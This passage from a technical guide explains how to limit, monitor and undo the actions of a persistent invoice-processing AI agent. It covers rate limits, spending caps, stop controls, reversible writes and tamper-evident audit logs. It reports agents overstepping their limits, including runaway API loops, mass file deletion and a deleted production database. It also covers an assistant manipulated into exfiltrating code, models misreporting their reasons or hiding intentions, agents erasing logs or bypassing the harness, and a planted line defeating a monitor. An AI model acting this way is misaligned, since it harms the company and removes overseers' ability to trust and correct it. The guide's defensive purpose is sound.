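The classifier grants whatever permissions the task description appears to need, so an attacker who can influence the description can also influence the permissions. A persistent agent's description should therefore come from the harness, not from incoming mail. The invoice agent's description would be the same for every invoice, so a classifier would be no improvement on its fixed permissions. A classifier would be more useful for a general assistant. A company could first run the classifier in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, in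 which it records the permissions it would have withheld but lets the task continue. After a few weeks, the company would know which refusals would have interrupted real work.

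## Rate limits, spending caps and reversible writes

A permission doesn't limit how many times an agent can use it. The invoice agent may propose entries of up to €5,000, and the posting program copies them to the ledger without human approval. If the agent starts proposing wrong entries that pass the program's checks, the damage depends on how many reach the ledger before someone notices and how many the company can reverse. A rate limit reduces how many reach the ledger, while delays, version histories and backups help the company reverse them.

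### The token bucket

The standard algorithm for rate limiting is the token bucket. Its tokens are only a count, unrelated to access tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour until it is full. Each operation uses one token and has to wait if the bucket is empty.

A program needs to store only two numbers, the current count and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the program does the following:

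1. It multiplies the time since the last update by *r* and adds the result to the count.
2. If the count is now above *b*, it lowers the count to *b*.
3. If the count is at least one, it subtracts one and lets the request through. Otherwise it holds or refuses the request.

In any period of length *t*, operations can use only the tokens already in the bucket, which are at most *b*, and those added during the period, which are at most *rt*. The number of operations that pass is therefore at most

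*b* + *rt*.

A simpler rule, such as 30 entries per clock hour, would let through 30 entries at 9:59 and another 30 at 10:00.

Suppose the company sets *b* = 20 and *r* = 30 an hour for the invoice agent's ledger entries, twice its usual 15 an hour. (These figures are illustrative, like all the others for this agent.) The agent can then make at most 20 + 30 × 8 = 260 entries in an 8-hour day, compared with its usual 120. If somebody notices a fault and stops the agent after two hours, it has made at most 20 + 30 × 2 = 80 wrong entries. Invoices above €5,000 wait for approval, so each entry is worth at most €5,000. If the company pays the entries without further review, its exposure, meaning the most harm the agent could do before somebody notices and stops it, is 80 × €5,000 = €400,000.

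A real fault would probably cost much less, because the check against purchase orders should stop many wrong entries and few would be just under €5,000. But a rate limit matters most when the other checks have failed, so the company should know the worst case.

The bucket belongs in the posting program, because a thief with the agent's database password could bypass a limit in the harness.

### Choosing the settings

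A tighter limit reduces exposure but delays legitimate work on busy days. Suppose the bucket starts full and 45 invoices arrive evenly over the next hour, perhaps because several suppliers bill at the end of the month.

| Capacity *b* | Refill *r* per hour | Most entries in two hours | Exposure | Invoices waiting after the busy hour | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 80 | €400,000 | 0 | None |
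| 20 | 15 | 50 | €250,000 | 10 | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 65 | €325,000 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 15 | 35 | €175,000 | 25 | 100 minutes |

The clearing times hold only if no more invoices arrive. If invoices keep arriving at the usual 15 an hour, a bucket that refills at 15 an hour leaves the queue at ten invoices until arrivals slow. The refill rate therefore has to be higher than the average arrival rate.

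Halving the refill rate from 30 to 15 lowers the exposure by €150,000. Noticing the fault after one hour instead of two lowers it by the same amount without delaying any invoices, so spending on monitoring may help more than a stricter limit. But a 40-minute delay in recording a bill won't matter to a supplier with 30-day payment terms, so an accounts department can use tighter limits than a team that answers customers in a live chat.

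### What to count

Limits on the number of tool calls are easy to set up, but calls differ too much for one limit to suit them all. The invoice agent makes 150 tool calls an hour, and a cap that allows those would also allow 150 ledger entries an hour.

| What to count | Why counting calls isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Writes | Most calls only read, so a general cap is far too loose for writes |
| Recipients | One email can go to 5,000 addresses |
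| Money | An entry for €4,900 uses one token, and so does an entry for €40 |
| Records read | One query can return every supplier in the directory |
| Model cost | One call can cost many times as much as another |

A separate bucket should limit the total value of invoices, with euros as the tokens. If the 108 small invoices a day average €600, they total about €65,000. A bucket with a capacity of €40,000 and a refill of €10,000 an hour wouldn't interfere with an ordinary day or the busy hour above. In two hours it would let through at most €60,000, compared with €400,000 under the limit on entries alone. Large invoices that a person has approved should not draw on this bucket, because a single €40,000 invoice would empty it and block the small ones.

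Companies usually pay for a model by the number of word fragments, called tokens, that it reads and writes. Input and output are priced separately, and the cost of a run is the total for all its calls. In a loop, this cost can grow much faster than the number of calls, because the harness resends the whole history each time. If every call adds the same amount of text, a run of 100 calls reads about 92 times as much as a run of ten. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the effect.

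### Runaway loops and caps that fail

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, documents a case in which an agent got stuck in a loop at an unnamed global financial-services company, with no attacker involved. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The company had given the agent read and write access to its billing databases so that it could reconcile anomalies in the ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent tried one correction after another. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

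That is four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. A token bucket with a capacity of 100 and a refill of 300 an hour, twice the invoice agent's usual pace, would have allowed at most 400 calls in that hour, for about $1,300. The limit might not have saved the transactions, since a few bad writes can do a lot of damage to a billing database. A staging table like the invoice agent's would have protected them better.

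Churchill, whose small firm runs its own agents unattended, argues that the company needed a spending cap that is checked before each paid call and halts the agent when reached. A spending dashboard would have shown the loss only after it happened. This seems right, but many settings that look like spending caps don't halt the agent.

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software company Maxio, discovered that an agent had used $1,000 worth of model time over a weekend, according to *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The agent's prepaid balance might have capped its spending, but Jenkins had set the account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026).

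Morales reported for Tom's Hardware that an attacker found a Google Cloud customer's forgotten public API key and sent 60,000 requests with it. The customer, who had a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, woke up to an $18,000 bill. An agent stuck in a loop can send requests just as quickly. A company should find out what its provider does when spending reaches the limit (some only send an email) and how far the provider's spending figures lag behind actual use.

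### Budgets for a single run

Microsoft makes a similar complaint about monthly caps in a post on TokenOps, its open-source tool for controlling the cost of agents. A monthly cap acts on a total that arrives only after the expensive run has finished. TokenOps instead gives each run its own budget, which ordinary code checks before every model call. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, the code lowers the limit on the answer's length or refuses the call.

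The tool's first serious bug occurred in a run with two agents. The run had a budget of $2, and a research agent passed its findings to a second agent that summarised them. Each agent's process counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft's developers fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger.

The same mistake would be more expensive in accounts. If the company ran three invoice agents at the end of the month, each with its own bucket of 20 that refilled at 30 an hour, they could make 240 entries in two hours. The exposure would be €1.2 million, compared with €400,000 if they shared one bucket.

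When several agents share a limit, TokenOps by default reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after the call. This is fast, but it lets several agents exceed the limit at about the same moment. The stricter setting checks the shared total on every call, which adds a short network delay. At 15 ledger entries an hour, nobody would notice the delay, so the stricter setting is the obvious choice. If the shared total is unavailable, the posting program should hold the entries until it returns.

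In Microsoft's tests, the average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within their budget rose from 67 to 96 percent. Microsoft ran only 27 trials, in scenarios it chose. Finishing within budget doesn't show that the answer was right, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap can't check this.

TokenOps can switch a run to a cheaper model when it has used about 80 percent of its budget. This would be unwise for the invoice agent, because cheaper models attempted far more unauthorised actions in Mellafe Zuvic's tests. An agent that writes to a ledger should stop at its budget limit and leave the invoice to a clerk.

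### Retries

Programs retry failed requests because many failures are brief. But if the ledger is overloaded, retries add to the load that caused the failures. They also multiply across layers. If the database library tries each request three times, the harness runs each failed tool call three times, and the model issues the same call three times, one entry can produce 27 requests.

The usual way to retry failed requests is to wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and to add a random delay so that programs don't all retry at once. Only one layer of the software should retry. Each write also needs an idempotency key, a label that lets the ledger detect a repeated request, because a request that timed out may have succeeded.

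Groups of agents can overload a system without any failed requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a scenario in which a small flaw makes several agents replan repeatedly and hand one another vague subtasks, until the traffic strains the whole system. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. The agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt such long-running tasks.

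When the bucket is empty, it is safer for the harness to hold the call than to return an error. An error such as "limit of 30 entries reached" may lead the model to look for a way around the limit, perhaps by combining two invoices in a single entry.

### Automatic pauses and the stop control

A rate limit slows a faulty agent but lets it keep running until someone notices. An automatic pause, often called a circuit breaker, stops the agent after a sign of trouble, and repeated errors are the easiest sign to detect.

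A short calculation can set the threshold. Suppose one tool call in twenty fails by chance. At 1,200 calls a day, a rule that pauses the agent after three consecutive failures would pause it needlessly about once every seven working days, and people would soon learn to restart it without checking. With a threshold of five, this would happen about once in ten years. Failures also cluster when there is a real fault, such as when the portal is down, and the company wants the agent to pause in those cases.

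After three failed attempts at the same invoice, the harness can set it aside for a clerk and move on, so that one bad invoice doesn't stop all the others. The harness can also limit the number of tool calls in each run. The invoice agent usually needs ten calls per invoice, so the limit might be 30. With that limit, a run that hit a corrupted value like the one in the Mandiant case would have ended after 30 calls.

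Some loops produce no errors because the agent keeps repeating a call that succeeds. TokenOps looks for repeated pairs of action and result. It first adds a correction to the model's input, then halts the run if the repetition continues.

An agent that tries to repair its own mistake may need to be paused early. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey Hearing, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The invoice agent, for example, could lose its write access but still read mail and draft replies.

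People also need a way to stop the agent themselves, using a control outside the agent, because the model may not follow a typed "stop". For the invoice agent, this could be a setting that the posting program reads before each entry and that the agent's database role can't change. The setting would also hold back entries still in the staging table, which the posting program could still post if only the harness were stopped. The company has to revoke stolen credentials separately.

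Any stop can leave an invoice half finished, with a bill on the portal and no entry in the ledger. The agent's nightly comparison of the two would normally find the mismatch, but it can't run while the agent is stopped, so an ordinary script should be able to run the same comparison. A person should investigate the cause of the stop before restarting the agent. TokenOps, for example, refuses every call after it halts a run until an operator resumes the run.

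Outsiders can exploit pauses and limits. Someone who sends the mailbox 200 junk invoices might use up the day's capacity or trip the circuit breaker, making real suppliers wait. Giving each sender a smaller bucket, checked before the shared one, prevents a single sender from doing this.

### Harm below the limit

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the claim as an allegation. If it is true, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to react in time.

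A bucket with the invoice agent's settings would have stopped the deletions after 20 files, but only if it counted files rather than commands, because a single command can delete a whole folder. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database with one call. Any rate limit that allows one call would allow this, so the agent must lack permission to delete the database, or a person must approve the deletion.

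A large disclosure may also take only a few calls. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff got a company's internal assistant to copy sensitive code repositories to an outside account by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The account was on GitHub, a website the company had approved. A limit on how much data could leave the company might have interrupted the transfer, although a repository under the limit can still contain all the company's passwords.

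Slow fraud is even harder to catch with a limit. One false invoice of €4,900 a week adds up to about €255,000 in a year, and the agent would record it among 600 genuine ones while staying well below its cap. The check against purchase orders and the clerk's daily sample of small entries might catch it.

### Making writes reversible

A wrong entry that gets through matters less if the company can easily undo it. Most business systems already have ways to undo entries, but whoever designs the agent's tools usually has to choose to use them.

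**Delayed sending.** The program that sends mail or payments holds each item for a set time, during which a person can cancel it. The delay is useful if it is longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. If the company holds every payment for 24 hours and somebody notices the fault after two, no money has left, and the company's exposure falls from €400,000 to the cost of correcting 80 entries. If the delay is *h* and somebody notices after a longer time *t*, the company has paid at most *b* + *r*(*t* − *h*) of the wrong entries. A day's delay does little harm when payments are due in 30 days. For email, a ten-minute delay is long enough to stop a loop from sending the same message to everyone, but not to catch an error that a clerk finds the next day.

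In **soft deletion**, the agent marks a record as deleted, which hides it from ordinary use. A separate program, with its own account, removes it for good after perhaps 30 days. Privacy law sometimes requires a company to erase personal data, so the company has to make sure the final removal happens.

**Versioned rows.** Every change to a row creates a new version and keeps the old one. Suppose the approver accepts a change to a supplier's bank account, the company's program records it as version 8, and a phone call the next day exposes it as fraud. An administrator can restore the old account with a command like this:

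```sql
UPDATE suppliers
SET account_no = 'previous account', version = 9
WHERE supplier_id = 118 AND version = 8;
```

The last line keeps the command from overwriting a later change. If a colleague has edited the row since, its version is no longer 8, so the command changes nothing and the administrator knows to look more closely.

**Compensating entries.** Accountants correct a mistake in a ledger by adding an entry that cancels it, rather than erasing the original. If an agent recorded €7,100 instead of €1,100, a clerk adds an entry of minus €7,100 and then one of €1,100. All three remain visible, so an auditor can follow what happened.

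Software engineers have a similar technique for jobs with several steps. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga pairs each step with an action that compensates for it, and when a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. If the ledger rejects an invoice after the agent has submitted it to the portal, the harness withdraws the invoice from the portal. SagaLLM, one of the systems *POLAR* describes, uses a language model to generate the compensating actions when it plans the job. The invoice agent makes the same two writes every time, so a programmer can write and test both compensating actions in advance.

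**Backups.** Backups must be kept under a separate account so that the agent's credentials can't delete them. Large cloud services also offer storage with a retention lock, which prevents anyone, even an administrator, from deleting the data before a fixed date. A live copy of the database doesn't count as a backup, because it mirrors deletions too. The company should restore a backup to a separate database and use it to replace only the damaged rows in the live one. Restoring last night's backup over the live ledger would erase everything the clerks have entered since.

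### Tests of undoing an agent's work

Little research exists on how well these controls work for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents and their memory offered any way to roll back changes. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports some small experiments. In one, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes made a later change, and the test program then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. One was a merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file. Each combination gave the same result on all four versions of the file tested.

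| Later change by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a different paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

The same thing happened with databases. When an agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database with its original state would have counted this as a success. A conditional command like the one for the bank account restored a row the agent had changed without disturbing changes to other rows, and did nothing if someone had since changed that row again.

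Waghmare and Sufi chose these artificial cases to probe particular weaknesses, and no two programs wrote at the same moment. The results show that a simple rollback can destroy later work, but not how often this would happen in a real company.

The company should test each "yes" in the column headed "Can the company undo it?" before relying on it, because reversibility can be misjudged. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools on a five-step scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system. Of 148 new ratings, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the others judged the action harder to undo. Some of the disagreement came from unclear definitions, which left open, for example, whether to count an automatic notification that outsiders might see. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on things the agent's developer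 doesn't control. When the testers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Undoing the agent's changes does not reset its memory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always roll back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which software can only partly reverse. The company has to keep the two consistent. The invoice agent's harness keeps a list of processed messages. If an administrator restores an older ledger but doesn't reset this list, the harness will skip the missing invoices and they will go unpaid. If the administrator resets the list but not the ledger, the agent will enter the same invoices twice, unless the idempotency keys stop it. *AgentRewind* (2026) proposes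 restoring the context and the environment together, while keeping a record of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. If the invoice agent tells one supplier what another charges, that supplier will still know the price after the message is deleted.

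Other losses are also permanent. The financial-services company couldn't undo its 15,000 API calls, and a bank can seldom recover a transfer once a fraudster has moved the money on. A supplier who sees a bill confirmed on the portal may ship the goods before the confirmation is withdrawn. Backups don't help in these cases, so a company has to stop the action before it leaves its own systems, by withholding the permission, requiring approval or holding the item in an outbox long enough for someone to check it.

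## Audit trails and monitoring

When a clerk finds a wrong account number in the ledger, the company has to find out how it got there and which other entries have the same error. The ledger contains only the result, but an audit trail can show both the cause and the other affected entries, provided the company decided what to record before the error occurred.

### What one record should contain

A good record covers one action and lets an investigator reconstruct it without asking the agent.

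| Field | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Whether the fault began when somebody edited the instructions or the vendor replaced the model |
| User or owner | Whom the agent was acting for, and who is responsible for it |
| Task | Which other actions belonged to the same job |
| Input source | What the agent had read, and who wrote it |
| Tool call and arguments | Exactly what the model requested |
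| Policy decision | Which rule allowed or stopped the call |
| Approval | Who accepted it, and when |
| Result | Whether it took effect, and which row to reverse |

A complete record for the invoice agent might look like this. The values are illustrative, and the hashes show only eight characters.

```json
{
  "record": 48213,
  "follows": 48067,
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z",
  "written_by": "posting-program",
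  "agent": { "id": "invoice-agent", "version": 41, "model": "example-model-3" },
  "owner": "accounts-payable-manager",
  "acting_for": null,
  "task": { "run": 20931, "trigger": "new mail" },
  "inputs": [
    { "source": "mail 7731, attachment 1", "origin": "outside", "hash": "9c4e17ab" },
    { "source": "memory note 61, saved from mail 6904", "origin": "outside", "hash": "52d0f3c8" }
  ],
  "tool_call": {
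    "tool": "propose_entry",
    "arguments": { "supplier_id": 204, "invoice_no": "2291", "order_no": "5530", "amount": 12400 }
  },
  "policy_decision": { "outcome": "needs approval", "rule": "amount above 5000", "rules_version": 12 },
  "approval": { "id": 932, "by": "finance-manager", "time": "2026-12-01T10:41:50Z", "uses": 1 },
  "result": { "status": "posted", "ledger_entry": 88120 },
  "previous_hash": "e07b6d24"
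}
```

The posting program writes this record when the €12,400 invoice reaches the ledger. The harness wrote an earlier one when the agent proposed the entry, and `follows` points to it. Nobody may edit an existing record, so each later event gets its own. If the system crashes while the invoice is waiting for approval, the earlier record still shows that the agent proposed it.

The `acting_for` field is empty because the agent enters invoices under its own identity. When the agent uses delegated access to search the mail of Ines, the accounts clerk, the field contains her name. The `uses` field counts how often the system has acted on an approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents that retried a step or resumed after a crash acted on the same approval several times. The fix was to keep this count in permanent storage outside the prompt.

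At roughly a kilobyte per record, the agent's 1,200 calls a day take up little more than a megabyte. Logs become unwieldy when they also contain everything the model read and wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that much of this material is repetitive and makes the useful parts harder to find. It also wants the results of tool calls logged in a form people can read. The record above therefore contains only a pointer to each email and its hash, and the text stays in a separate store.

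### Following text through the agent's memory

Suppose a supplier's email mentions a new subsidiary, and the agent saves a note about it. Three weeks later, the agent reads the note and books an invoice to that subsidiary. A log of tool calls records the saved note and the invoice but not the connection between them.

Summarising can also remove restrictions and qualifications from text. When the model's input grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17 percent of the restrictions users had set. Similarly, an agent condensing its notes for memory can turn "The supplier claims its account has changed" into "the supplier's account has changed". Researchers found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with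 how much authority its source had eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever text moves from one place to another, including into and out of memory. They tested this on 240 runs, half normal and half with a planted fault. The six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each, included a forged source label, a restriction lost in a summary, an approval reused after a rollback and a subordinate agent exceeding its permissions.

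| What the log covered | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Every movement of text, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The high scores are unsurprising, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults themselves and designed the record to expose them. They say the method still needs wider testing with live models. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but by the rule of thumb used earlier for approvals, the true rate could be as high as 2.5 percent. At that rate, the invoice agent's 120 invoices a day would produce about three false alarms.

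The share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent when the record left out the links between each piece of text and its source. It fell to 65 percent without the approvals and the identifiers needed to check a rollback, and to 83.3 percent without the comparisons of text before and after a summary. A company that can add only one thing to its tool-call log should probably add the source of each input.

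Writing each extra record took almost no time, between 12 and 82 microseconds at the median, not counting the checks that call a model.

### Why a model's stated reason is not proof

An investigator can also ask the agent why it entered €7,100. The agent will usually give a fluent answer, for example that the scan was blurred. But the model generates that answer like any other text, so the answer may not describe the computation behind the entry. If a fraudster's email influenced the entry and is still in the model's input, it can influence the explanation too.

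Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the harness writes every record. They didn't test this assumption, but it is sensible for an audit system. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions. A company can store the agent's stated reasons as leads to investigate, provided it labels them as the model's output and never copies them into the fields for policy decisions or approvals.

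A better way to find a cause is to change the suspected input and run the job again. Suppose an agent requested a change of account after reading an email that contained the sentence "our bank has merged, so use the account below". The investigator can run the job 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it, in a copy of the system that can't reach the real ledger. Each version needs repeated runs because the model's output varies. If the agent requests the change 18 times with the sentence and never without it, the sentence is very likely the cause.

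This test needs the stored inputs, the agent's instructions from that day and the same model. If the vendor has since withdrawn the model, a test on its successor is weaker evidence. Reading the log alone often isn't enough. Shah and Kathrotia report that on a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, the best of three early automated methods identified the responsible step in 14.2 percent of cases.

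### Which job an action belonged to

An accurate record of every action may not show which job each action was part of. Suppose an agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary and writes a report, within a few minutes and for the same user. An investigator would find one job if they grouped these actions by time and two if they grouped them by application. They could find five if they grouped them by trace, a label that links the steps of one connected computation.

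This example comes from *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026), which also proves that the problem is general. If a log doesn't record which job each action belonged to, it looks the same however the actions were divided between jobs. With two possible jobs, five actions can be divided in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways, and the log alone can't rule out any of them. The proof is almost trivial, but it means that no analysis software can reliably recover the information afterwards, so the company has to record it when the agent acts.

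Mishra and Sharad, who work for the log-analysis company Splunk and its owner Cisco, propose a gateway between agents and their tools. It works as follows:

1. When a user or service gives the agent a job, the gateway creates an identifier for the job and ties it to that user's or service's authenticated identity.
2. It attaches the identifier to every tool call made for the job. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, that part gets its own identifier, which points back to the original.
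3. It translates each application's operations into common terms such as "read", "write" and "share", so that one search covers all applications.
4. If a call arrives without a job identifier, the gateway marks the call as unassigned instead of guessing.

The gateway doesn't need to read prompts or documents. It treats any labels the agent supplies as hints, because a hijacked agent could attribute its actions to somebody else's job.

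Mishra and Sharad compared this with three ways of reconstructing jobs from ordinary logs, using simulated work. The table shows medians.

| Method | Actions found: parallel tasks | Actions found: several agents | Actions found: many retries | Possible groupings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By trace | 6% | 100% | 4% | 1 |
| By time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 130 to 10,856 |
| By trace, time, user and tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,107 to 107,718 |
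| By the gateway's identifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Traces did badly because the median job was spread over 35 traces when its tasks ran in parallel and 55 when there were many retries. The methods based on time usually found every action, but the study doesn't report how many unrelated actions they included. Their result is hard to judge without that number, because a method that put a whole day's log into one job would also find every action.

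The gateway's perfect score follows from its design and covers only the calls that pass through it, a share the simulation set at 80 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the alternatives' weakness than of how well a gateway would work in a real company. In a small test with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes to each record and less than a third of a millisecond to nearly every call.

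The invoice agent can use its run number as the job identifier, as in the record above. An investigator should also be able to search by person, because a dishonest employee could spread one theft over many small jobs. The identifier shows whose authority the agent acted under, but that person may not have wanted the action. For example, if a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent forward a price list while working for Ines, the log will correctly attribute the action to her job.

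### Finding agents in Microsoft's logs

Companies that use Microsoft's cloud have several logs to combine. Entra's sign-in logs record when an identity obtains access, and its audit logs record changes such as the creation of an account. The Microsoft Graph activity logs show what an agent did with its access, because they record individual requests, such as those to read mail or send messages.

In a June 2026 copy of its FAQ, Microsoft states that the Graph activity logs don't distinguish agent identities from other identities. An agent's request appears as an application's, and a request from an agent's user account looks like a person's. To find out whether an agent made a request, administrators have to match the identifier in its record with the sign-in logs.

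The same list's similar statement about Entra's audit logs seems to be out of date. A September copy of Microsoft's logging documentation describes an `agentType` field in the audit logs and an "Is Agent" filter for sign-ins. It mentions no such change to the Graph activity logs, so the matching is probably still necessary there.

The administrator filters the sign-in logs for agents, collects their identifiers and searches the Graph activity logs for those identifiers. The filtering has to cover all four types of sign-in log, because an agent's sign-ins can appear in any of them. A company with only a few agents can keep its own list of identifiers and skip most of this work.

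Some audit records are easier to use because they identify the agent. The security company Red Canary shows an example from Microsoft Purview, a compliance service. An agent had sent a suspicious email on a user's behalf, with "invoice" in the subject line, and the record includes the identifiers of both the agent and its blueprint.

Existing monitoring rules may also miss agents. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that these rules don't recognise the new agent types. Microsoft says Graph activity logging requires a paid licence and a place to send the logs, so a company should check that logging is switched on before it needs the records.

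### Making changes to the log visible

The agent must not be able to write to its own log store, because it could then erase evidence, as the patch agent does in the Australian Signals Directorate's firewall example. The directorate recommends isolating agents in environments "with no write access to logs". For the invoice agent, the harness and the posting program send records to a separate logging service, which accepts new records but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. The agent has no tool that reaches this service and no credentials for it.

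An administrator or a thief might still get into the store, so the logging service also links the records in a hash chain. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the content of record number *i*, and *H* is the function that computes a hash, then the hash of the record is

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*r<sub>i</sub>*, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

Each hash therefore depends on the record's own content and on the hash before it. Suppose somebody changes the amount in record 48213 from €12,400 to €2,400. The record's hash will no longer match the `previous_hash` in record 48214. Deleting or swapping records also breaks the chain. An auditor can detect any of these changes by recomputing the hashes in order, which takes seconds for a year's records.

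Someone with full control of the store could alter a record and recompute every later hash, so the chain would still look valid. They could also delete the last hour of records, because a shorter chain is still valid. The company should therefore copy the latest record number and hash to a place that the store's administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor's system. If it does this every hour, an attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of records undetected.

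Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, a system that links records of an agent's actions in a chain and can publish summary hashes on a public ledger. In tests with artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records, and it added about 48 microseconds per event.

### What a hash chain can't show

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the records since the logging service stored them, but a record may have been false from the start. If an attacker controls the harness, the service will store whatever the harness sends. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this case from their design, as well as the case where an operator can rewrite the store.

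Text from outside can also corrupt a record if the software is poorly designed. In another study they cite, a monitor looked for source labels in the text that tools returned, and a single planted line stopped it from flagging most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The harness has to assign the label itself, based on which tool returned the text.

The chain also can't reveal an unrecorded event. If the agent finds a way to reach the ledger without going through the harness, the log has no record of the access and the chain stays intact. Shah and Kathrotia list such side channels as an open problem, along with attackers who flood the log with events.

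The best remedy is to compare the log with records kept by other systems. If the ledger gained 121 supplier invoices in a day and the log contains 120, somebody should look for the extra one. The posting program can make a similar check on each entry by looking for the harness's record of the proposal. A thief who uses the agent's database password from another machine can add a proposal but can't create that record. Mishra and Sharad also suggest checking for tools that normally produce records and suddenly stop, since the agent may be using another route.

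### From records to alarms

Even a perfect log does not limit losses if nobody reads it promptly, and the directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Most companies therefore need software that searches the logs and raises an alarm.

An alarm that sounds accurate can still be nearly useless if harmful calls are rare. Suppose it flags 90 percent of harmful calls and only 1 percent of harmless ones, and the invoice agent makes one harmful call in 100 days. (These figures are illustrative.) The agent makes 120,000 calls in that time, so the alarm goes off about 1,200 times for harmless calls, or 12 times a day. The share of alarms that are real is

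0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01 × 119,999) ≈ 1/1,300.

If each alarm takes three minutes to investigate, a reviewer would have to spend 60 hours over the 100 days to have a 90 percent chance of catching one harmful call. The approval studies suggest that the reviewer will stop looking carefully long before the 100 days are over.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every harmful call would be right in only about one of every 1,200 alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and so does monitoring fewer calls.

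| Calls watched | Harmless calls flagged | False alarms in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 a day | 1% | 1,200 | 1 in 1,300 |
| All 1,200 a day | 0.1% | 120 | 1 in 130 |
| The 120 ledger entries a day | 1% | 120 | 1 in 130 |
| The daily bank-detail request | 1% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

The last two rows assume that the harmful call is a type the alarm covers. The alarm on bank details would miss a false invoice, so the company needs several narrow alarms, each for a particular kind of harm.

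Better records also reduce false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a monitor that caught most attacks in recorded agent runs but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. At that rate, the invoice agent would produce 35 false alarms a day. A monitor without access to approvals has to treat every large invoice as suspicious, including the 12 a day that the finance manager has approved.

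The most reliable alarms check for events that should never occur. The company could start with these:

- a ledger entry with no matching proposal in the log
- an approval that the system has used twice
- activity under the agent's identity while the harness is switched off
- a break in the hash chain

Alarms of this kind can trigger an automatic pause, but the alarm with 12 false positives a day would stop the agent every 40 minutes on average. Its results belong instead in a queue that a clerk can sort by amount and review once a day.

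Monitoring should also cover what the agent fails to do. In a safety test for coding agents that Shah and Kathrotia mention, neglected duties were more common than forbidden actions, and the available monitoring models caught at most 49 percent of the problems. The invoice agent's duties are simple enough for ordinary code to check. The code can verify that, by the end of the day, every message in the invoice mailbox has led to a ledger entry, a request for approval or a note explaining why a clerk has to handle it.

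### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

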